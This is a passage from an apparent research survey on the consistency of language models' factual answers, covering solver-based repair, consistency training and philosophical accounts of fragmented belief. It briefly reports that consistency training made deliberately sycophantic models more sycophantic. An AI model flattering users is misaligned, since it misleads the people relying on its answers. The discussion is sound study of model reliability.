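This threshold does not prevent contradictions. If five runs give Bergen as someone's birthplace and four give Oslo, both triples pass. Requiring at least six of ten runs would prevent such contradictions for single-valued relations, if no single run gives two answers, but it would reduce the Babylon graph to 4,877 triples. The stricter graph would be closer to a set of answers that the model gives reliably, but would have more gaps.

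Even that graph would depend on the wording of a single prompt, which was used for all ten runs. Giordano and Razniewski left variations in wording to future work. In the question sets, rewording alone often changed the answer, so a triple that persists across ten runs of the same prompt may still disappear when the prompt is reworded.

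## Methods that repair or train away contradictions

Repairing a model's contradictions can help test how consistent its knowledge already was. If a few changes make its answers consistent and also make more of them correct, its knowledge was probably mostly consistent to begin with. If it takes many changes, or accuracy stays the same, that conclusion is harder to defend. Some methods change the answers after the model gives them, while others train the model to answer differently.

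### Weighted MaxSAT

Most programs that change answers afterwards use weighted MaxSAT, short for maximum satisfiability. They give a solver a list of statements and rules, each with a weight, and the solver finds the truth values that break the least total weight. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, used the model's confidence in each answer as its weight. Suppose a model gives the first two answers below and a person adds the rule:

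- "A poodle is a dog" is true (0.9).
- "A poodle is an animal" is false (0.6).
- If a poodle is a dog, it is an animal (0.8).

There are only four possible repairs, including leaving everything as it is:

| A poodle is a dog | A poodle is an animal | What this breaks | Cost | Cost if the first weight is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | False | The rule | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| True | True | The second answer | 0.6 | 0.6 |
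| False | False | The first answer | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| False | True | Both answers | 1.5 | 1.1 |

With the original weights, the lowest-penalty option flips the second answer, and both answers are then right. If the model is only 0.5 confident that a poodle is a dog, the lowest-penalty option flips that answer instead, which makes the two answers consistent but both wrong, when one was right before. If the rule weighs only 0.5 and the answers keep their original weights, breaking the rule has the lowest penalty, so the contradiction stays.

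*Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (2026) uses weighted partial MaxSAT, in which the solver must satisfy all hard clauses but can break soft ones for a penalty. For a knowledge graph, "nobody was born in two different cities" could be a hard clause and each of the model's answers a soft one.

### Where the rules come from

BeliefBank asked Macaw, the question-answering model from the magpie example, more than 12,000 yes-or-no questions about 85 animals and plants. The team took BeliefBank's 2,612 rules from ConceptNet and the dictionary database WordNet, and filtered many of them by hand. Some rules are implications, such as "if something is a dog, it has a tail", and others exclude combinations, such as being both a bird and a fish.

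The solver raised consistency, which is one minus the violation rate, from 73% to 96%. It also raised F1 from 69% to 86%. F1 combines the share of true statements that the model accepts with the share of accepted statements that are true, so a model gets no credit for rejecting everything. Macaw had accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. For example, it accepted that a poodle is a bathroom. Much of the repair therefore came from rejecting false statements that Macaw had accepted. For example, Macaw accepted both that a pine is a plant and that a pine is a vertebrate. Rejecting "a pine is a plant" would have conflicted with "a pine is a tree", so the solver rejected "a pine is a vertebrate".

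The same process can introduce errors. Macaw correctly labeled "a rat is a cat" false, but the solver changed the label to true because rats have tails and catch mice. Weak backward rules, such as "if it has a tail, it is a dog or a cat or ...", probably contributed. The team had added them to stop the solver from labeling everything false.

The gain in F1 is weaker evidence than it looks, because people labelled only some of the test facts. The team labelled the rest by applying the same rules that the solver enforced, so enforcing them tends to move the answers toward the labels.

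In *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022) replaced the fixed list of rules with a second model that predicts whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. In an example of their method, ConCoRD, a model's top answer for the capital of both Georgia and Afghanistan is Tbilisi. The second model detects the conflict, and the solver changes the answer for Afghanistan to the next candidate, Kabul.

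On BeliefBank's questions, ConCoRD raised F1 from 83.1% to 91.4%. With the handwritten rules, the same solver reached only 86.2%, although consistency was slightly higher. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that estimating the rules and discarding doubtful ones worked better than applying a fixed list rigidly. The gain was much smaller on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. ConCoRD used a relevant sentence from a document to choose among four candidate answers, raising a T5 model's F1 from 31.4% to 32.8%. Always choosing the best candidate would have given 39.3%.

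Maieutic prompting repairs a model's answers using explanations from the same model. In *Maieutic Prompting*, Jung, Welleck and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 to explain why a statement is true and why it is false, then questioned each explanation in the same way to build a tree. They kept branches that ended in an explanation GPT-3 accepted while rejecting its negation, or the reverse. A separate inference model decided which explanations conflict, and a solver then chose truth values for the whole tree. On CREAK, a set of claims about named entities, accuracy rose from 60.3% to 85.2%. A simpler method that gives GPT-3 knowledge it has generated itself before asking the question reached 75.4%, so at most about ten points of the gain come from the tree and the solver.

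*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) introduced REFLEX, which comes closer to testing a model against its own rules. REFLEX asks the model what would make an answer true, checks whether the model accepts each of those reasons and the step from them to the answer, and then repeats this for each reason. The resulting graph for one question has more than 350 statements on average. In one example, the model accepts that giraffes and spiders both give live birth, and is more confident about spiders. Its answer that mammals give live birth supports the claim about giraffes, while other answers contradict the claim about spiders, so the solver rejects the claim about spiders.

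| Method | Source of the rules | Consistency (%) | Accuracy or F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeliefBank | People, using public databases | 72.5 → 96.0 | 69.3 → 85.8 |
| ConCoRD | A separate inference model | 83.5 → 92.0 | 83.1 → 91.4 |
| Maieutic prompting | GPT-3's explanations and a separate inference model | – | 60.3 → 85.2 |
| REFLEX | The model itself | 87.0 → 96.1 | 79.4 → 79.9 |

The last row is for EntailmentBank, a set of science questions, and the other two question sets gave similar results. The sizes of the gains can't be compared across rows because the rows use different questions and models, and even the two rows that use Macaw start from different scores.

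The solver is built to increase consistency, so a rise in consistency alone is weak evidence of improvement. Accuracy is more informative, and it rose clearly only where at least some of the rules came from outside the model. The outside rules may have supplied knowledge the model lacked, or REFLEX's model may have written poor rules. Kassner and colleagues examined 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong. About 30% lacked an important rule, about 30% involved a false belief that the solver failed to correct, and about 10% involved a bad rule. For instance, the model inferred from "some people don't mind not moving for an hour" and "breathing is a kind of movement" that some people don't mind not breathing for an hour.

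### Removing claims instead of reversing them

A solver that flips an answer adds a claim that the model did not make. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) only deletes claims, and looks for the largest consistent set that can be kept. It searches for minimal conflicts, which are inconsistent groups of claims that become consistent if any one claim is removed. Macaw's three answers about magpies are such a group. A repair must delete at least one claim from every group, and deleting a claim that several groups share resolves all of those conflicts. A language model judges which claims conflict, so its errors carry over to the repair.

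Deleting a claim to resolve a contradiction can remove a true claim and leave the false one. Suppose a graph contains "a magpie is a bird", "a bird has wings" and "a magpie does not have wings". If the third claim is deleted, a reasoner can still derive that magpies have wings from the other two. If "a magpie is a bird" is deleted instead, the false claim remains and nothing in the graph contradicts it.

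*Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) has the model help repair contradictions. When a solver finds that a new answer conflicts with earlier ones, the program shows the model the conflicting claims. The model can change its latest answer, for example from "follows" to "unknown", or keep the answer but weaken what it commits to. If neither works, it can withdraw earlier claims. The program accepts a revision only if the solver confirms the result is consistent, and it stops after a few attempts. This method makes fewer changes to earlier answers, but it favors the answers the model gave first.

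### Three ways to train for consistency

Repairing answers after the fact requires a solver whenever the system answers new questions, so other researchers have tried to change the model itself. According to *VAL-Bench* (2025), they can't just build the rules of belief revision into training because nobody has a reliable way to measure contradiction or implication directly in a network's internal states. Training therefore has to work through the model's answers.

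Pres and colleagues describe three ways to combine their consistency score φ with an ordinary training objective L, such as accuracy on known answers. Here p is the model's distribution over answers, E[φ] is the average score when answers are sampled from it, and λ sets how much consistency counts:

- **Hard constraint:** maximize L, allowing only models with E[φ] = 0.
- **Soft constraint:** maximize L + λE[φ].
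- **Projection:** maximize L − min KL(q‖p), where q ranges over all perfectly consistent distributions.

The third formula, as published, has a plus sign before the distance, but the sign must be minus if the aim is to make the model more consistent.

Suppose a model accepts "Marta is Ida's mother" with probability 0.9 and "Ida is Marta's child" with probability 0.6. If it answers the two independently, it says "yes" to both with probability 0.54 and "no" to both with probability 0.04, so the answers agree 58% of the time and E[φ] is −0.42. A hard constraint excludes this model and any other that has a nonzero chance of giving contradictory answers, so it is more an ideal than a practical method. A soft constraint lowers the model's score by 0.42λ. Projection finds the closest consistent distribution by discarding the mixed answers and rescaling the rest, which gives 93% for "yes" to both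 and 7% for "no" to both. The distance to this distribution is −ln 0.58, or about 0.54, and training reduces it.

ParaRel's consistency loss is a soft constraint that penalizes a model for answering paraphrases of the same query differently. The same approach can be used to train on implications, which matter more than paraphrases for filling gaps in a knowledge graph.

### Training on what the model's own statements imply

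Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, start from the observation that models are often better at judging how statements relate than at judging whether they are true. A model that can't say how old Charlie Chaplin was at his death may work it out when given his dates. Their method uses this ability to produce training data:

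1. The model writes some statements, or people supply them.
2. For each statement, the model writes others that follow from it or contradict it.
3. The model estimates how likely each statement is to be true, and a program selects the most probable combination of truth values that respects the implications and contradictions.
4. The model trains on the statements marked true. For fact-checking, it also learns to label the others false.

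Step 3 resembles MaxSAT with hard rules. In the original poodle example, marking both statements true has a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, and marking both false has a probability of 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. If the model's confidence that a poodle is a dog drops to 0.5, these become 0.20 and 0.30, so both statements would be marked false and the model would train on two errors.

Akyürek and colleagues prove that a simplified version of the method must help on a question if two conditions hold. For example, if a model correctly answers a question related to its starting statements 40% of the time, training improves that answer when the starting statements are right at least 80% of the time and seeing a correct one raises the 40% to at least 50% (0.4/0.8) on average. The method can therefore improve a model without outside facts, but only where the model is already mostly right.

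In experiments with Llama 2 7B, the method raised accuracy on CREAK from 71.7% to 83.5% without using outside facts as training data. Accuracy was 80.0% when the model was trained only on the starting statements in which it was most confident, and 77.5% when the consistency check was skipped. Results varied by roughly three to five points between runs, so it is unclear how much the implications added to accuracy.

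Akyürek and colleagues also tested pairs of similar claims in which one is true and the other false, such as "Zendaya was raised in the US" and "Zendaya was raised in Scotland". The third column, calculated from their published accuracy figures, shows how often the model rejected both claims.

| Training | Accepted both (%) | Rejected both (%) | Both right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4 | 18.4 | 36.8 |
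| Confident starting statements only | 20.4 | 28.8 | 47.6 |
| With contradictions | 12.0 | 36.8 | 47.6 |
| With implications and contradictions | 19.2 | 27.6 | 49.6 |

The full method reduced contradictions by about 15 percentage points, but the share of pairs in which the model rejected both claims rose by 9 points. Rejecting both isn't a contradiction, but it means the model rejected the true claim. The version with the fewest contradictions rejected both claims most often. Still, the share of pairs with both answers right rose by nearly 13 points, so the model's improved consistency did not come only from rejecting more claims.

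The method also reduced the reversal curse. After training on facts about celebrities' parents, the model answered 48.3% of the reverse questions correctly, compared with 2.2% after ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy in the original direction fell from 95.3% to 87.9%. For facts that link a description to a person, reverse accuracy rose only from 3.0% to 15.7%. The model probably improved because it trained on the implications it wrote, some of which were reversed facts. This fits Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding that a model must be trained to produce a name before it can give that name as the answer to a reverse question. The result doesn't show that the model would reverse a new fact without first writing out the implications.

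The results for edited facts were similar. After ten edits, the model correctly answered up to 41.7% of multi-step questions about the edits' consequences, compared with 0.7% with ordinary fine-tuning. After 1,000 edits, the best version scored 15.4%, compared with 4.1%.

### Training on logical rules

Another approach penalizes a model for breaking rules that people supply. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, call the resulting models LoCo-LMs. They use the semantic loss from *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017), which is

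loss = −ln P(the answers satisfy the rule)

where the calculation treats the answers as independent. With the original poodle answers, the rule fails only if "dog" is true and "animal" is false, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The loss is −ln 0.46, or about 0.78. For yes-or-no answers like these, the semantic loss is exactly the distance in Pres and colleagues' projection objective.

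A model can reduce this loss by assigning a higher probability to "a poodle is an animal", but also by assigning a lower probability to "a poodle is a dog". *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* notes that consistency training can harm factual accuracy for this reason. The remedy is to add a known fact to the rule. If the rule also requires "a poodle is a dog" to be true, it is satisfied only when both statements are true, so the model can no longer reduce the loss by lowering the probability that a poodle is a dog.

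Calanzone and colleagues trained models on statements about seven entities in BeliefBank and tested them on 85 others. Macaw reached an F1 of 96% and a consistency of 99% after this training, compared with the 91% they report for ConCoRD on both measures. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same statements reduced F1 to 3%, because about 90% of the statements were false and the model learned to label almost everything false.

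The results for Llama 2 7B show that one kind of consistency doesn't guarantee another. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Additional training | F1 on facts | Consistency on implications | Consistency on negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Facts only | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Negation rules | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| Implications and known facts | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Implications, known facts and negation | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

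The model trained on implications was almost perfect on facts and implications, but it gave the same answer to a statement and its negation 99% of the time, apparently because it had learned to ignore "not". Training on all the rules fixed most of this but lowered the scores on facts and implications. Calanzone and colleagues report no harm to fluency, but perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 52.3 to 62.2 for the model in the last row.

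The training did transfer to new entities. In another experiment, the team trained Llama 2 on properties of six classes, such as dogs and boats, and tested it on 432 subclasses. F1 rose from 0.21 to 0.72 and consistency on implications from 0.41 to 0.80. But consistency on reversed implications (if something is not a mammal, it is not a dog) fell from 0.84 to 0.59.

Models trained on BeliefBank's implications also violated fewer implications in EntailmentBank, a different dataset. Training on negation alone did not help there. EntailmentBank is a weak test of transfer because the team treated every statement in it as true, so a model could pass by always answering "yes".

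Yuan and Vlachos (2025), in *Capturing Symmetry and Antisymmetry in Language Models through Symmetry-Aware Training Objectives*, trained models on 14 symmetric and antisymmetric relations from Wikidata. Given a sentence such as "Country A borders country B", the model judges whether the version with the names swapped follows from it or contradicts it. RoBERTa-large scored at chance before training and 100% afterwards. It also scored 100% when codes replaced the names, so it wasn't relying on familiar entities. One of the training methods needed as few as 48 examples.

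That result covers new entities but not new relations. The data has 14 relations, so a model could learn which of them are symmetric without learning how to recognize symmetry in a new one. The test also puts the original fact in the prompt, so it does not show that the model could recall Marta when asked about Jonas. Accuracy on a general inference test fell by between 5.8% and 21.5%, depending on the training method.

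Whether new knowledge spreads may also depend on how a model stored related facts before training. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models can build new facts on knowledge that already had a linear form in the network. If so, the same training could work for some relations and fail for others in the same model.

### Consistency without content

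The main objection to these training methods is that a model can become consistent by being uniformly wrong or by committing to very little. This happened with ParaRel's consistency loss when the team dropped the ordinary training loss, and the rise in pairs of rejected claims after deductive closure training is a milder case. Pres and colleagues accept the objection and reply that developers should optimize accuracy and helpfulness alongside consistency, or apply consistency training later while limiting how much the model's original behavior changes.

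This reply works where correct answers are available, which is why LoCo-LMs need known facts in their rules. But most of the triples in a large graph have no trusted label, and for these the training can only push answers toward those the model already tends to give. Pres and colleagues cite work by Africa and Mani (2026) in which consistency training made deliberately sycophantic models more sycophantic. Akyürek and colleagues warn that their method may also reinforce false claims in some domains. Anyone who reports a gain in consistency should therefore also report how many claims the model accepts and how many of those in a labelled sample are true.

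Even with good labels, making a model more consistent does not always make it more accurate. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) applied the semantic loss to neural networks for 18 tasks, mostly outside language. On average, F1 changed by no more than 0.02. The largest gains, 0.11 to 0.15, were on sudoku, where the rules allow very few answers. By analogy, rules should improve accuracy more for capitals, where each city belongs to one country, than for friendships, where almost any combination of answers is possible.

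### The original model or a new system

BeliefBank and REFLEX leave the language model unchanged. Kassner and colleagues attribute the repaired beliefs to the system of model, rules and solver. They call REFLEX's explanations faithful to that system's reasoning and make no claim about the reasoning inside the language model. If the model denies that a poodle is an animal and the solver changes that answer, the graph contains the corrected claim, but the model on its own will still deny it.

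We can still learn about the original model from a repaired graph if the model's other answers already supported the correction. The best evidence comes from a BeliefBank test that used no solver. Before each question, the researchers gave Macaw three of its own earlier answers about the same animal or plant, chosen at random. F1 rose from 69.3% to 77.8%, compared with about 72% when the earlier answers concerned other entities. Macaw already had information relevant to many of the questions it got wrong, and it used that information when given its earlier answers. Consistency did not improve, staying at about 72%.

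A direct test would be to ask the unchanged model about each flipped claim in new wordings. If it usually gave the repaired answer, the repair would describe something the model already treats as true. If it kept giving the old answer, the correction would come from the rules and the solver. The weights alone cannot distinguish these cases, and when several repairs score about the same, we may learn nothing about the model from which one the solver picks.

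Training removes the mismatch between the graph and the model's answers by changing the model, so a graph extracted from a LoCo-LM is poor evidence about the original Llama model. That is fine for an engineer who wants reliable answers, but an auditor who wants to know what a deployed model treats as true also needs the original answers, with a record of every change and the rule that prompted it.

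## Whether inconsistent answers can express one set of beliefs

An auditor who keeps a model's contradictory answers unedited might still be recording one view of the world, with errors introduced by unreliable questioning. The answers might instead mix several views or reflect no settled view. The first two cases call for different kinds of knowledge graph, and the third calls for none.

### What a contradiction does to a graph

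In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement. Suppose a graph has Ida born in both Bergen and Oslo. Nobody has two birthplaces, so the Oslo triple implies that Ida was not born in Bergen. The Bergen triple makes "Ida was born in Bergen or Paris is in Peru" true, because an "or" statement is true if either part is. But the Oslo triple rules out the first part, so Paris must be in Peru. A reasoner that applied these steps without restriction could add any triple to the graph.

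A repair removes the contradiction, but there are usually many possible repairs. *Priority-Based Conflict Resolution in Inconsistent Relational Databases* notes that conflicts are often independent, so the number of repairs can grow exponentially. Ida's two birthplaces allow two repairs, and each further two-way conflict doubles the number, so twenty such conflicts allow 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 repairs. If the only rule is that each person has one birthplace, every repair keeps exactly one of each person's candidate cities, as *Prioritized Repairing and Consistent Query Answering in Relational Databases* (2009) notes. Three people with two, three and four candidate cities would have 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 repairs.

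*Disjunctive Databases for Representing Repairs* (2008) shows that when there is one such rule, a compact list of either-or statements, such as "Bergen or Oslo", can represent all the repairs without writing each one out. With two rules, the list can grow exponentially. Where the law allows only one spouse, marriage has two rules, that each wife has one husband and that each husband has one wife. If a model answers that Jonas is married to Marta and Karin, and that Karin is married to Jonas and Per, one repair keeps two couples (Marta with Jonas, Karin with Per) and the other keeps only Karin with Jonas. A weighted MaxSAT solver would choose between them by total weight, and a small change in the weights could change which couples it keeps.

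### Keeping what every repair shares

In *Consistent query answers in inconsistent databases* (1999), Arenas, Bertossi and Chomicki avoided the choice by accepting only answers that hold in every repair. Wijsen's *Foundations of Query Answering on Inconsistent Databases* (2019) gives the example of a table that lists one supplier twice, with statuses of 10 and 15, and another supplier with a status of 20. The first supplier's status is unknown, but it is lower than the other's in both repairs, so the comparison can be accepted. In the same way, if the graph places both Bergen and Oslo in Norway, Ida was born in Norway in every repair, although neither city is her birthplace in all of them.

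This method never attributes a claim to a model by arbitrary choice, but it discards many claims. If 99 wordings produce "Bergen" and one produces "Oslo", it drops both cities. Suppose each new wording has an independent 5% chance of producing a rival birthplace. After 20 wordings, 64% of people would have at least one rival (1 − 0.95²⁰), and the graph would lose their birthplaces. Testing more wordings would leave fewer birthplaces in the graph, even if the model's usual answers were all correct.

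Omissions cause a different problem. If a graph contains (Marta, spouse of, Jonas) without the reverse, either adding the reverse or deleting the original satisfies the symmetry rule. If both count as minimal changes, the marriage does not hold in every repair, so the method drops it. On GPTKB v1.5, it would drop most marriages, because few appear in both directions. Wijsen describes another definition of a repair that minimizes deletions, which suits databases whose main fault is missing facts. Under that definition, the only repair adds the reverse triple.

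Computing the shared part can also be slow. For common types of query, deciding whether an answer holds in every repair is coNP-complete, so no known method stays fast on every large database. Many simpler queries are easier to answer because they can be rewritten as ordinary database queries.

### Five readings of the same answers

Suppose a model gives Bergen as Ida's birthplace in response to seven English wordings and Oslo in response to three German ones. There are at least five ways to record this:

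| Reading | What to record about Ida |
|---|---|
| One graph of best answers | Born in Bergen |
| The part all repairs share | Born in Norway |
| A graph with probabilities | Bergen 0.7, Oslo 0.3 |
| Several graphs, indexed by context | Bergen in the English graph, Oslo in the German one |
| No graph, only tendencies to answer | How often each prompt produced each city |

A graph of best answers makes sense if the disagreements are slips. If someone named the wrong city in one of ten interviews, a biographer would treat it as a mistake rather than a second opinion. The graph is best justified when the model's usual answer also predicts its replies to new wordings, and least justified when two answers are nearly tied, as Rome and Florence were for BERT-large.

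The beliefs that all repairs share suit an auditor who would rather miss a belief than attribute one falsely. For example, before accusing a developer of releasing a model that holds a dangerous falsehood, the auditor would want a claim that does not depend on how anyone resolved the contradictions.

Probabilities preserve more information. Storing a probability for each complete repair also makes it possible to answer combined questions, such as whether Ida was born in Norway (here the probability is 0.7 + 0.3 = 1). A probability for each triple is not enough, because it does not determine how likely two triples are to be true together. If Ida and Nora each have a 0.5 chance of having been born in Bergen, the chance that both were born there could be anything from 0 to 0.5.

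But the figure of 0.7 doesn't show that the language determines the answer. It implies a 30% chance of "Oslo" in any language, whereas the model never gives that answer in English and always gives it in German. Two graphs, one for each language, would predict all ten replies. Giordano and Razniewski's extraction runs provide some support for indexing by language, because they overlapped far less when the prompt language changed than when nothing changed. But even repeated runs in English shared only about half their entities, so each language's graph would itself be unstable.

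The case for having no graph is strongest when nothing identifiable in the context explains why the answers change. Even adding a full stop changed multilingual BERT's consistency. If most variation were like this, a list of prompts and reply frequencies would be an accurate record. Such a list would give no basis for predicting replies to new prompts, so evidence that one can predict them counts against this reading.

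### Beliefs in fragments

The idea of several graphs has a precedent in philosophy. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), David Lewis reported that he had once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that a nearby railroad ran roughly north to south, and that the two were nearly parallel. These beliefs were inconsistent, and in classical logic every statement follows from inconsistent beliefs, yet Lewis did not believe every statement.

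Lewis explained this by dividing his beliefs into overlapping fragments, each consistent, that he used in different situations. One fragment contained the direction of the street and another the direction of the railroad. Both contained the claim that they were parallel, but no fragment contained all three claims. On this account, a person believes whatever any one fragment contains, but can safely draw conclusions only from premises in the same fragment. Someone reasoning from a model's answers could therefore combine two triples from the English graph, but not one from the English graph and one from the German.

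Lewis also considered counting only what every fragment contains. He accepted this as a legitimate notion, but it leaves out claims the person explicitly affirms. The idea is the same as keeping what all repairs share, but applied to fragments.

When Lewis noticed the contradiction, he concluded that both the street and the railroad ran roughly northeast–southwest. A minimal repair would instead have deleted just one of his three claims, which is enough to make the other two consistent, and so would have kept at least one of the wrong directions. A solver's repair of a model's answers may likewise differ from what the model would answer if a user pointed out the conflict.

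Some results from language models fit Lewis's account if one treats the text in a prompt as one fragment, because the models did better when the relevant claims were together in the prompt. GPT-3 models could reverse a fact given in the prompt but not one learned in training, and Macaw answered more questions correctly when the prompt contained some of its own earlier answers.

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, describe a human counterpart of the reversal curse. Jack rarely sees his neighbor Beatrice Ogden, who lives in apartment 23-H. When someone mentions her name, he immediately recalls the apartment, but when someone asks who lives in 23-H, he can't recall the name. If Jack simply believed that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H, he should be able to recall each from the other, and if he simply lacked that belief, he should be able to recall neither.

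Elga and Rayo therefore argue that a description of someone's information has to include the conditions under which it is available. They use an access table, with one row for each condition. In GPT-4's table, the row for questions that give Tom Cruise's name would contain his mother's name, and the row for questions that give her name would contain nothing.

Elga and Rayo want the rows of an access table to be fine enough to account for as much behavior as possible but coarse enough to give a reasonably systematic description. This standard helps to distinguish a model with several graphs from a model with none. Two rows, one for each direction of a relation, form a compact pattern when they apply to thousands of facts. If every wording of every question needs its own row, the table explains nothing, because it only lists tendencies to answer.

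Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, argues that fragments do not correspond to anything psychological in the contexts where philosophers usually invoke them. This objection matters less for access tables, which Elga and Rayo intend to be neutral about how a mind works inside. A model could thus have an English graph and a German graph in the access-table sense without having two separate stores of facts. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, defends the fragmentation approach but lists how to construct such models among its open problems.

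Limited access may also come from how a thinker processes what is represented, which *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes from fragmentation. Calderon and colleagues found that written reasoning recovered many facts that models had failed to recall directly. This seems closer to the processing account, since the facts were available but took extra steps to reach.

### Inconsistency in a reasonable believer

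The preface paradox suggests that some inconsistency might be reasonable. An author believes every claim in a carefully researched book but, knowing that long books contain mistakes, writes in the preface that at least one claim is false. The claims and the preface cannot all be true. In *Fragmentation and the preface paradox*, Lai (2025) says philosophers often take this to show that beliefs can be rational one by one and still inconsistent together, but argues that no rational beliefs in the example are inconsistent once we stop treating a person's beliefs as a single body.

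Inconsistent answers can also come from one coherent set of probabilities. If a graph has 1,000 triples, each with an independent 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is about 0.004% (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). A model can therefore answer "yes" to each triple and "no" when asked whether the whole graph is free of errors, and both answers fit the same probabilities. The conflict appears only when each probability is converted to "yes" or "no".

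This defense doesn't cover most of the contradictions in the earlier tests. Two rival birthplaces cannot both have a probability above one half, because their probabilities can add up to at most one. The defense works better when a contradiction takes more claims to produce. A model could give each of the three Macaw answers about magpies a probability of up to two-thirds without breaking the rules of probability, since at least one of them must be false.

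Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, represent a single fragmented state of mind as a family of probability assignments, each tied to a different choice situation. A knowledge graph built this way would have separate probabilities for English and German prompts, which would record both the uncertainty within each language and how the probabilities differ between languages.

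### Standards for belief

Some researchers object that a language model cannot have beliefs because it only predicts text. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selects for passing on genes, and people still track the truth in some domains, because doing so is useful. A model might likewise track truth because this helps it predict text. Whether any model does so is an empirical question, and Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for something inside a network to count as belief-like:

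- **Accuracy:** It should mostly be right about plain matters that the model has had the chance to learn.
- **Coherence:** It should be largely consistent, remain the same when a sentence is reworded, and extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
- **Uniformity:** It should work in the same way across subjects.
- **Use:** The model should rely on it when choosing what to output.

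All four are matters of degree, and none is sufficient alone, because other properties can satisfy it too. Being believed by most Westerners, for example, tracks truth on most plain facts and is also fairly coherent. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that other researchers had selected for accuracy alone. When they added negated sentences, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

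The internal measurements meet these standards only in part. Truth probes were accurate on simple sentences, but one trained on "larger than" sentences got almost all "smaller than" sentences backwards. Herrmann and Levinstein would count this as a failure of uniformity, because a direction that flips between subjects can't be decoded the same way for all of them. There is little evidence of use, because few studies changed the internal representation and checked what the model then answered.

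Herrmann and Levinstein want coherence partly because it lets us understand a model as having roughly one view of the world. If a model's verdicts on "Seven is larger than two" and "Two is smaller than or equal to seven" differed sharply, it would be unclear what the model believed. Their standards therefore fit a single graph best, whether or not the graph includes probabilities. A model whose answers require separate graphs for English and German would partly fail on coherence, though each graph might do well if tested alone.

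### Whether people would pass

People would fail a strict test of logical consistency. Lewis contradicted himself about a street, and Jack omits a fact that his own answer implies. Elga and Rayo add a puzzle that asks for an English word ending in "mt". Most people who can spell "dreamt" already have the answer but need time to find it. In *The Fragmentation of Belief*, Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021) contrast fragments with the popular metaphor of a single web connecting all of a person's beliefs. If human memory is fragmented, a graph extracted from a person would also have missing links and conflicting answers.

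Inconsistency alone doesn't show that models lack beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein make this point by noting that people aren't perfectly coherent either, but are coherent enough for the notion of belief to be useful. The comparison between models and people depends on how much inconsistency there is and what happens to it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, judge that models' beliefs depend far more on context than those of humans or animals.

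Lewis stopped making his mistake once he noticed it. A model may correct itself when a user points out a contradiction, but without stored memory or further training, the next conversation starts from the same weights and can produce the same contradiction.

It is hard to compare the consistency of models and people fairly. Researchers can ask a model the same question in 20 wordings, each in a new conversation, but a person would remember the earlier answers and try to stay consistent with them. Much of people's apparent consistency could come from this memory.

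### One degree of belief per question

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single hidden number can predict a model's responses to many prompts about the same question. They used 500 cases in each of three domains. A model had to judge whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, or which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result.

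For each case, the model received 16 prompts. One asked for a probability, two asked for a rating on a five-step scale, and 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet at stated odds. Smolin and Wilder assumed that each case has a hidden degree of belief z between 0 and 1, and that for each decision

logit P(yes) = α + β × logit(z)

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. The number α sets how readily the model answers "yes" to that prompt, and β, which must be positive, sets how strongly its answer depends on its belief. For example, a belief of 0.8 has odds of 4 to 1. If α is 0 and β is 2, the logit doubles, which squares the odds to 16 to 1, so the model answers "yes" 94% of the time.

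Smolin and Wilder fitted these numbers on some cases and tested them on others. They estimated z from the three probability reports and predicted the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable of the nine models, the predictions put about 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order (a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95), compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variation in these models' responses, and far less for weaker models. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions.

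This is strong evidence against the view that capable models have only separate tendencies to answer. The method also predicted decisions in a domain or type of prompt that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting the formula, which a list of past replies could not do. For a single question, the result favors a graph with probabilities. For the best models, the answer to a single request for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance that all the other responses gave together.

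Some contradictions are also less serious than they appear. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to act on an equivalent probability threshold. Such a model might estimate a 60% chance of an event and still refuse favorable odds on it. The two responses conflict, but the same z can predict both if each type of prompt has its own α and β. This difference was largely absent in the strongest model shown, GPT-5.6 Terra.

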